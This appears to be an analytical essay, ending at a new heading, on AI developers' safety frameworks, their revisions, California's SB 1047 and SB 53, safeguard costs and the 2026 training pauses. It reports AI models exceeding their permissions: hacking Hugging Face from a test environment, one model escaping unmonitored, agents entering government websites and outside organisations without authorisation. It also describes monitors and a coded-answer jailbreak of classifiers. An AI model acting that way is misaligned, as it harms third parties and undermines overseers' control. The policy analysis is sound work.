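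The redactions further limit what outsiders can learn. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had removed a lot from METR's assessment and that this made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

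### Telling learning from retreat

A developer might revise its framework because it has learned something or because it is no longer willing to keep a difficult commitment, and it can publish the same revision with the same explanation in either case. Outsiders cannot tell which motive it had, but they can look at when and how it made the change.

Timing is probably the most useful sign of why a company loosened a rule. A company that does so while the threshold is still far away gains little immediately, so its stated reason is more believable. Google DeepMind's early decision to drop autonomy as a misuse risk therefore looks like learning. Anthropic's change to insider security and its removal of the entry-level researcher threshold look worse, since both came when the old wording was about to matter. Anthropic should have offered more evidence for its reasons because of this timing, though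 the timing does not prove them false.

Advance notice of changes would also help. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. Publishing a draft a month or two earlier would add little delay, given that version 3.0 took a year to prepare. A company could still tighten its rules at once in an emergency, as OpenAI did with its monitoring.

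Outside review is missing where it would be most useful, which is when a company changes its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which in April gained powers over reviews of risk reports, is only consulted. Anthropic also commissions a yearly third-party check of whether it followed its procedures, but a company that loosens a rule and then follows the looser version would pass.

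A developer could also agthat a looser rule will never apply to a model it has already begun to train. It could still loosen its rules for later models as it learned more, but it could not release the current model under them. Anthropic has no such rule, and it has told investors that it may rewrite its policy again. If it now weakens its requirements for automated research, it will be changing the terms of a threshold it has already met.

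## Whether the frameworks prepared the way for law

A law could stop a developer from loosening a threshold that its own model has just met. In 2023, Anthropic called its framework a prototype for regulation, and several governments now require developers to have a framework. Comparing what developers asked legislators for with what the laws now require helps show how much the frameworks contributed to those laws.

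### What developers asked Congress for in 2023

OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, seven months before his company had a safety framework. He suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He proposed an American or global agency to issue the licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

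The written version, Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was a little looser, because it mentioned licensing "or registration". Registration would show who is building powerful models, but the government could refuse permission only under licensing. Altman also wanted companies to test models before release, with outsiders involved, and to publish the results. He accepted that AI changes quickly, so he proposed that a broad range of experts, not the companies alone, write the standards and keep updating them.

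Dario Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first policy and just after several companies had promised the White House that they would test their models. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said legislation could go further by making such tests compulsory and requiring models to pass them before deployment. He also wanted tests at regular checkpoints during training, oversight of the testing by NIST, the federal standards agency, and binding cybersecurity standards for the companies that store the models. He said these measures might slow AI development substantially and that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

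Amodei knew that the science of testing was in its infancy. He proposed funding research on measurement at the same time, so that the compulsory tests would be meaningful. He also did not think that companies could manage the danger by themselves. Even if the responsible ones succeeded, he said, others could build a dangerous model from scratch, steal one or adapt an open one. *The Future is Here*, a summary of the hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also reports his view that private action was not sufficient.

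This testimony does not fit well with his later claim that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the important risks. In July 2023 he was already asking for compulsory tests, starting with biological and cybersecurity risks, which most developers still test for. The later claim is much closer to what Anthropic said in 2024 than to his testimony.

By December 2023 Anthropic had a safety policy, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told a Senate forum that such policies could be "a valuable prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation". His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) said the company expected to learn a lot by trying out its ideas and would share the results with policymakers. He hoped early versions would produce evidence about how to turn safety from a general concept into routine technical work inside fast-moving companies.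 This promise is specific enough to check, and California gave Anthropic an opportunity to keep it within a year.

### What Anthropic told California it had learned

Senate Bill 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have made something like the frameworks a legal requirement. Each developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a "safety and security protocol". In a July letter to the state Assembly, Anthropic (2024) called this protocol broadly similar in spirit to its own policy and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

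The bill also set standards for the protocol's contents. A developer's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could sue for large penalties if the protocol did not meet the standards, even if nobody had been harmed. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance.

Anthropic applied its safety policy to two major product launches and found it effective and not too burdensome for a company that could afford frontier models, so it supported requiring every frontier developer to have a plan. But the first launch exposed many ambiguities in the policy, even after months of drafting. Anthropic concluded that the state "should not prescribe or enforce" what a plan contained, because an agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about what works.

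Here the prototype did roughly what Kaplan had promised. A company tried a rule on itself, found out which parts were practical, and told legislators. But Amodei had also considered the science immature in 2023, and he concluded then that the government should impose tests and pay to improve them. Anthropic could fairly reply that NIST specialises in measurement and a new state division would not, but that difference does not explain why Anthropic wanted the state to enforce no standards at all.

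Anthropic's fuller answer was to rely on courts instead. If a weak plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with an attack planned on a laptop, for which courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

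Under this proposal, companies could write whatever they liked, but could be sued and made to pay damages if they wrote it badly. The idea has advantages, since a company usually knows more about its models than a regulator does, and nobody has to agree beforehand on how likely a catastrophe is. But the worst harms may cost more than any company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would do less to deter companies from causing these harms, which are the most important to prevent.

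Wiener said that his August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill.

The other three companies were more hostile to the bill. OpenAI opposed it in a letter that August, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws would drive away talent and slow innovation. Meta objected that holding developers responsible for what others did with their models would discourage open releases. Google also raised objections. Of the four, only Anthropic eventually told the governor that the bill was probably worth having.

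### How Altman came to reject prior approval

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked him how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasts this with his endorsement of licensing two years earlier, when the other party was in power. A defender could say that the two answers address different proposals, since in 2023 Altman wanted licences only for models above a high threshold, while Cruz asked about approval for AI in general, in terms that invited a hostile answer. But Altman did not draw that distinction when he had the chance. Most of his explanation was about access to data, chips and infrastructure, which a licence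 for dangerous models would not necessarily restrict.

When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said that it was not and that some policy was good. But he said he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned how the world works. He also told the committee that NIST did not need to set standards, though it could help. The other three witnesses, from Microsoft, the chip company AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, all said NIST was needed.

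Altman wanted the industry to work out the standards first, so that a government body could then adopt them and make them "more official". This is the simplest form of the prototype argument. It leaves open what happens if the industry sets the standards too low, or if the government adopts only the convenient ones.

Altman then gave a poor example. He said people want products that are generally safe, and that airline passengers trust the aircraft without testing it themselves. They can do so partly because a government agency has approved it first, and he had called that kind of process disastrous a few minutes earlier.

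### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend a policy, and Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on their report of June 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that the company said had plagued SB 1047. The table compares the July 2024 version of SB 1047, Anthropic's requests at the time, and the law that California eventually passed.

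| | SB 1047, July 2024 | What Anthropic asked for | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety plan | Had to meet standards in the bill and consider state guidance | The company's choice | The company's choice, within broad topics |
| Penalties before any harm | For an inadequate plan | For failing to publish or carry out the plan, lying about it, or creating an imminent catastrophic risk | For failing to publish or keep to the framework, among other breaches |
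| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | None comparable |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, including for contractors | Employees who report false statements about the plan or breaches of it | Also covers specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Not a separate report | Not requested | Confidential summaries to the state |
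| Liability after a catastrophe | State could sue | A bad plan counts against the developer in court | No special rule |

SB 53 closely matches Anthropic's letter, including the fifteen-day deadline. The letter may not have caused the resemblance, because the expert group's work came between the two and the group could have reached similar conclusions independently. The law also goes further than the company requested on whistleblowers and internal use.

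The last row, on liability, matters most. Anthropic had called liability the core of its proposal because it was meant to give companies a reason to write good plans once the state stopped checking their contents. California let companies decide what their plans contain but did not adopt that liability. A developer can now lose money for breaking its framework but faces little penalty for writing a weak one.

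Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every model, and another says only that they may. If both skip the outside tests for one release, only the first has broken its framework, although the public is equally unprotected in both cases. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer the second wording. OpenAI's compliance document, for example, says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which OpenAI could hardly breach.

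Anthropic's best argument for the law is that it stops companies from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic expected that developers of increasingly powerful models would otherwise face growing incentives to do so. If disclosure is compulsory for everyone, a company that discloses its risks does not lose out to one that hides them. This is a decent argument, and it would hold even if the law required only what a careful company already did.

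### Europe and the question of a federal law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter sets out which risks developers of the most powerful models should assess and what they should report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on this chapter and only secondarily on what company frameworks have in common. METR first proposed such frameworks, so its choice suggests that by 2025 the European text was the more useful starting point for writing one.

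Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it gave up a convenient way of showing that it does. Its objection makes it hard to describe the code as something the whole industry wrote for itself.

All sides in the United States say they would prefer one national law, but they disagree about what states should do in the meantime. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as meeting the state's requirements if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. At the 2025 hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft warned against pre-approval requirements "including at state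 levels", and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, complained about a patchwork of overlapping rules.

A federal law that overrides state laws, known as pre-emption, would create a simpler single standard, but it protects the public only if it is at least as strong as the laws it replaces. Until Congress passes a law, a company that opposes state rules because it wants federal ones is in practice asking for no rules.

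In December 2025, Anthropic repeated its federal proposal, calling for "flexible, lightweight requirements" on the largest developers. Those developers would have to publish a framework and a system card for each model, and lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal was close to SB 53 and left companies to set the standard of safety. It was more modest than the compulsory tests with pass marks that Anthropic's chief executive had once asked for.

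### Which promises became binding

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than naming its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law requires. The new framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It describes how Anthropic grades its models' capabilities, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

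The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says it describes what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Keeping the policy separate from legal requirements makes sense, because a company that could be fined for missing any published goal would publish fewer ambitious ones. Anthropic, for instance, would probably put much more modest goals in its public roadmap. The drawback is that outsiders cannot enforce the promises they care about most.

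In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it openly dropped its commitment to pause, which was in the document it had already designated as voluntary. This did not contradict its earlier statement, which ruled out only quiet abandonment. A transparency law can make a company explain why it is dropping a commitment without preventing it from doing so.

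OpenAI made the same division when it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and said the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The Frontier Governance Framework serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of a fuller document under the European code.

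OpenAI's compliance document is the best available evidence of which parts of a voluntary framework became law and what the law added.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
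| Risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Biological threshold | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | The same |
| Allowance for error in tests | No stated safety buffer | "Appropriate safety margins", with no figure |
| Stopping development | A Critical model must wait until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No explicit rule to halt |
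| Changes to the text | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI's decision, with reasons published within 30 days |

The law added to OpenAI's voluntary commitments. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 but had to return to the subject because the European code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. In its compliance document, OpenAI also promises safety margins, which the Preparedness Framework does not mention. It must decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it reviews the whole compliance document at least once a year.

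Much of this lacks substance, though. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, defines no levels for it, and expects monitoring after release to often work better than testing beforehand. The new definition of harm is also less demanding than it looks. The legal figure for financial loss is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's own, yet the company's middle and top levels for biology and cyberattacks are worded almost exactly as in the Preparedness Framework. The wider definition of catastrophe did not lead to a lower threshold, because OpenAI alone sets the threshold.

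OpenAI's compliance document also has no equivalent of its strictest promise, the rule that stops work on a Critical model. Under the document, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve further development if the risk is acceptable. The document covers models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" models it uses internally. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a test environment, so the document's main procedures may not have covered them, although the rules on reporting incidents could still apply.

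### Tested content or a ceiling

On the companies' reading of this history, the frameworks gave legislators material that had already been tried out. A press release from Wiener's office on the California Senate website supports this reading, saying that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Anthropic made the same claim in February 2026 about SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code, all of which require frameworks. OpenAI's compliance document also fits, since regulators now receive thresholds that the company had used for a year.

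Critics can answer that the frameworks set an upper limit on what the law would demand. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. Altman and Amodei had both asked for more than SB 53 requires before their companies had frameworks.

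The order of events is weak evidence of cause. Congress passed neither man's proposal in 2023, and by 2025 the chairman of the Senate committee was attacking even guidance documents as Orwellian. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, not that voluntary frameworks had made it unnecessary. Without the frameworks, California might well have ended up with no law rather than a stricter one. Anthropic, at least, does not deserve blame for the veto, because it had told the governor that the amended bill was probably good.

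The companies' reading has a different problem. The law adopted the parts of the frameworks that least needed a trial, such as publishing a document and reporting accidents. The developers' real test was whether thresholds and safeguards work, and California left those to them. Anthropic could argue that this was the right lesson, because some of its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. But its filters for biological weapons proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and SB 53 does not require other developers to install them.

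The frameworks probably made a law easier to pass, but also made a weak law look sufficient. They gave legislators a format, a list of risks and some evidence that companies could bear the burden, but much less of the content that would make one framework safer than another. Europe's code is a partial exception because it added duties and risks that the companies had not chosen, and one of the four refused to sign it for roughly that reason.

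Against the charge that companies are writing their own rules, Altman has claimed that the industry needs room to work out the right standards, and Anthropic warned in a 2024 letter that fixing rules too early risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. This is a good reason to let companies draft the rules, but neither Altman nor the letter gave a date or a test for when the drafting would be finished.

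Anthropic also replied that SB 53 was only a start. It wanted developers to disclose more about their tests, and it worried that a threshold based on computing power (10^26 operations in training) could miss some dangerous models. It also wanted regulators to have the power to update the rules, a change from 2024, when it had objected to giving a state agency wide latitude to define standards. In June 2026 it asked Congress to require independent testing and give the government authority to block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Amodei had requested similar measures in July 2023, before Anthropic had a framework to offer as a prototype.

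## Whether safety and rapid progress have proved compatible

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that the tests he wanted might slow AI development substantially. Developers defending their own frameworks are usually more optimistic and suggest that a company can be careful without giving up much speed. This combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that safeguards slow development only slightly, that safety work helps the business, and that a careful company can stay at the frontier.

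Anthropic has made the claim about cost most directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the kind of filter that Anthropic later put on Claude Opus 4. It concluded that "defending against universal jailbreaks while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable". On 24 February 2026 Anthropic wrote more broadly that it had implemented its ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

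Amodei made the other two claims in his essay of 30 November 2026, which Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes at length. He wrote that of the thousands of people Anthropic had tried to hire, "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice X". He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic's strategy requires it to stay near the front so that rivals have a reason to copy it, and Amodei wrote that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

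OpenAI is more guarded. On the same day, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, it argued for shared standards so that progress can continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". This implies that safety and progress would be compatible under common rules, but not that they already are.

### What the safeguards cost to run

Both companies have published percentages for some of their safeguards, but the percentages measure different things.

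| Safeguard | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | 23.7% | Extra computing power needed to run a model with the filters, compared with running it without them |
| | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in the share of ordinary Claude.ai traffic that the system refuses |
| Anthropic's filters, 2026 | About 1% | Extra computing cost of running the model |
| | 0.05% | Share of ordinary traffic that the filters flagged in a trial alongside the live product |
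| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | Roughly 20% | Computing power the monitors use, relative to what the monitored models use to produce their output |

None of these figures is a share of a company's total spending or total computing. The two refusal figures mean that the 2025 filters refused about 38 more requests in every 10,000, rightly or wrongly, and that their successors flagged about 5.

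*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first prototype filters withstood more than 3,000 hours of human attacks, but refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power. The researchers then trained a lighter version to block information on chemical weapons. With these filters, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them, but these attempts came from automated tests. Anthropic had not yet shown that a single system could be both practical to use and able to withstand determined human attackers.

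Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came much closer to achieving both in one system. The old design used one classifier for the question and another for the answer, and attackers had got past it by having Claude answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together, which is harder to fool but used about 50% more compute. To offset this, they added a first screen that passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The screen needs very little compute because it uses calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer.

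The finished system needed a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. If the old pair added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the single classifier would have added about 36%. A fortieth of that is 0.9%, which fits the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's summary. The finished system was also the most robust the team tested. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

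This is the best evidence that a company can greatly reduce a safeguard's overhead by working on it, but it also shows how flexible the word "reasonable" is. Sharma and colleagues had considered an overhead of 23.7% viable, while Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote a year later that the same overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Both descriptions may be fair, since a company can tolerate an overhead and still be glad to get rid of it. But outsiders should not give much weight to the word when Anthropic applies it to ASL-3 as a whole, for which the announcement gives no figure. The percentages for the filters don't include the protection of model weights or the staff time, across several departments, that Karnofsky described.

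OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the work a model does to produce its output. The figure's base excludes the computing power that reinforcement learning then uses to update the model, so Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine" can mislead. If inference were half of a training run's computing, the monitoring would add about 10% to the run's total computing. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

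OpenAI's monitoring overhead is still far more than 1%, probably because its monitors have a harder task than Anthropic's filters, which look for a narrow class of content. OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, which requires following a long series of actions. OpenAI's method is similar to Anthropic's. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more expensive investigators, so OpenAI's overhead may fall too. But its models are also doing longer and more complicated work, which gives the investigators more to read.

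### Whether caution has helped the business

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 did not prevent rapid growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March to $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 in an $81 billion offering.

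They may not have caused any of it, though. In 2025 most of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that built Claude into their own products, and they may simply have wanted the most capable model. To show that safety attracts customers, Anthropic would need evidence that some chose Claude over an equally capable rival because of its safeguards. Amodei's evidence is mostly about recruits. Mowshowitz points out that job candidates know which reasons Anthropic likes to hear, so rivals may get a false impression of how much a practice matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

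Anthropic gave investors a gloomier account in its listing papers of 26 October. Tech Trenches quotes the company's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies have to list everything that might go wrong in such papers, so this is not a forecast, but it does show that Anthropic's lawyers thought safety had commercial drawbacks. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to stay true to its mission.

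### The pauses and delays of 2026

The largest sacrifice Anthropic has described is delaying Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. That is a large loss by the industry's standards, although only Anthropic can say how long the lead was or what Mythos would have earned.

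OpenAI's slowdowns began in July with its response to the breach of Hugging Face. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then checked each workload before deciding whether to restart it.

OpenAI's framework prompted the next restriction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The framework requires those safeguards only once a model reaches the Critical level, and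 OpenAI had not yet established that Astra had, so it acted a little earlier than the framework required.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra as reasons, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost, but wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The 20% overhead does not include these costs and delays, which are probably larger.

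According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. That claim became harder to defend on 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The most likely trigger was an incident Anthropic had revealed in July, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

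OpenAI's eleven-day stop in September also followed incidents. The company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). By 30 November, OpenAI was describing the stop as time for safety and security work, and citing the competitive disadvantage it caused as a reason for common standards (A News). It gave the stop as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards (Infocom). That description is accurate but omits the earlier failure of OpenAI's own containment.

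#### A more persistent model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and attributed the decision to its safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

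Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness", which means getting it to keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, as customers want, but it also seems to have been more willing to take unauthorised actions. This complicates the claim that safety helps the business, because the same persistence can make a model both more useful and harder to control. Altman could still be right that the model would not have been good for users, since few companies want an agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task.

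#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's most recent delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training, and needed time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

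Anthropic also moved staff to the work. It started with dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, and then added more than a hundred others, including some senior team leaders. It built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

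Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase about half of a three-month lead. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, and at that rate a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have earlier. But the actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic has continued research and development on a smaller scale and some of what it learns will go into the delayed model.

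Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic can confirm the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The newsletter accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had already told investors about one of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The six-week delay will not affect customers until the next generation of models is due, so Anthropic's current sales don't show what it cost.

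### Whether slower releases refute the claim

On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its new safety cases and alignment checks "slow the pace of model releases" but give it more confidence to go ahead safely. This contradicts any defence of frameworks that promises safety without a loss of speed.

Most developers would defend the weaker claim that a company can move more slowly than it might have and still move fast. Amodei's September essay takes this position, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, not halting training or technical progress. On this reading, OpenAI's sentence is good news, because an if-then commitment is supposed to cause delay when its condition is met, and a safety check that never delayed anything would be weak.

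Few of the delays in 2026 came from an if-then commitment. The clear case is OpenAI's Astra restrictions in August, when a result came close to a published level and the company attributed the slowdown to its framework. OpenAI's other stops followed incidents or the poor behaviour of a single model, and Anthropic attributed its six-week delay to new standards it had set for itself. These decisions show that both companies will accept some loss of speed for safety, but they are much weaker evidence that a written framework makes them do so.

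The incidents also suggest that OpenAI might have lost less time by being more careful earlier. Until August it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. If OpenAI had already accepted the monitoring overhead it accepts now, it might have caught that model early and avoided some of the stoppages that followed. This is plausible, but the monitors might also have missed the escape.

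Nobody can tell from what has happened so far whether safety and rapid progress are compatible, because each company has only one history. Anthropic grew quickly with a framework, and might have grown faster or slower without one. The leading developers all have frameworks, so there is no good comparison group. In August PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies, but Meta had a framework too, and Zuckerberg later said that the company had held back its Muse agent for months. Share prices don't settle the question either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

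The claim that a careful company can stay at the frontier has held up best so far, but it has not been tested hard. A harder test would require a company to slow down for a long time while its rivals did not. OpenAI stopped for days or weeks at a time, and by the time Anthropic announced its longer delay, OpenAI was also releasing models more slowly. Neither company has yet been cautious alone for a year.

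The burden that safeguards have imposed so far may not predict the burden at the next level of capability either. Anthropic's filters became a small burden partly because they guard a narrow field and leave the rest of the product unchanged. When models became dangerous at hacking, OpenAI had to rebuild the systems in which it trains them, and stop work while it did so. Anthropic warned in February that what it had found with ASL-3 "may not remain true" at higher levels. It cited a report by RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Engineering like that of Cunningham and colleagues will not make such security a small burden if a company cannot build it alone.

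Both companies' recent statements are consistent with a belief that caution will increasingly put a developer at a disadvantage. Amodei argued in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. That argument makes sense only if safety work cannot keep up when development moves at full speed. OpenAI has promised to support international standards for when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Either company would have much less reason to want its competitors bound by the same rules if it were confident that careful developers would win anyway.

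## What developers concede self-governance cannot do

Developers who ask for common rules admit that their own are not enough. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The phrase "as a complete solution" leaves open that frameworks can do some good. Developers have given three reasons why self-regulation is incomplete. A company cannot bind its rivals, it cannot build some of the safeguards it may need, and the public cannot rely on its judgement of itself. These problems need to be considered separately because a law that deals with one may do little about another.

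### One careless company is enough

Amodei worries about rivals mainly because they could endanger the public. Even if Anthropic and most other developers operated completely safely, he wrote, it would take only "the defection of one company to put the public at risk". If six companies each had an independent 95% chance of keeping their safety promises over some period, the chance that all six would keep them would be about 74%, and it would fall further as more companies learned to build dangerous models.

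OpenAI has mostly described a commercial problem, in which a cautious company falls behind its competitors. A careless company is a separate problem, because it would endanger the public even if caution did not put companies at a disadvantage. Such a company might be incompetent or might not believe in the danger.

The companies also cannot easily solve this by agreement. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. By November he had concluded that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

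There is a limit to what Anthropic can expect from a race to the top, because recruits and customers have less influence over a company that can do without them than over one that cares what they think. Amodei also concedes that the strategy has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Security beyond any company

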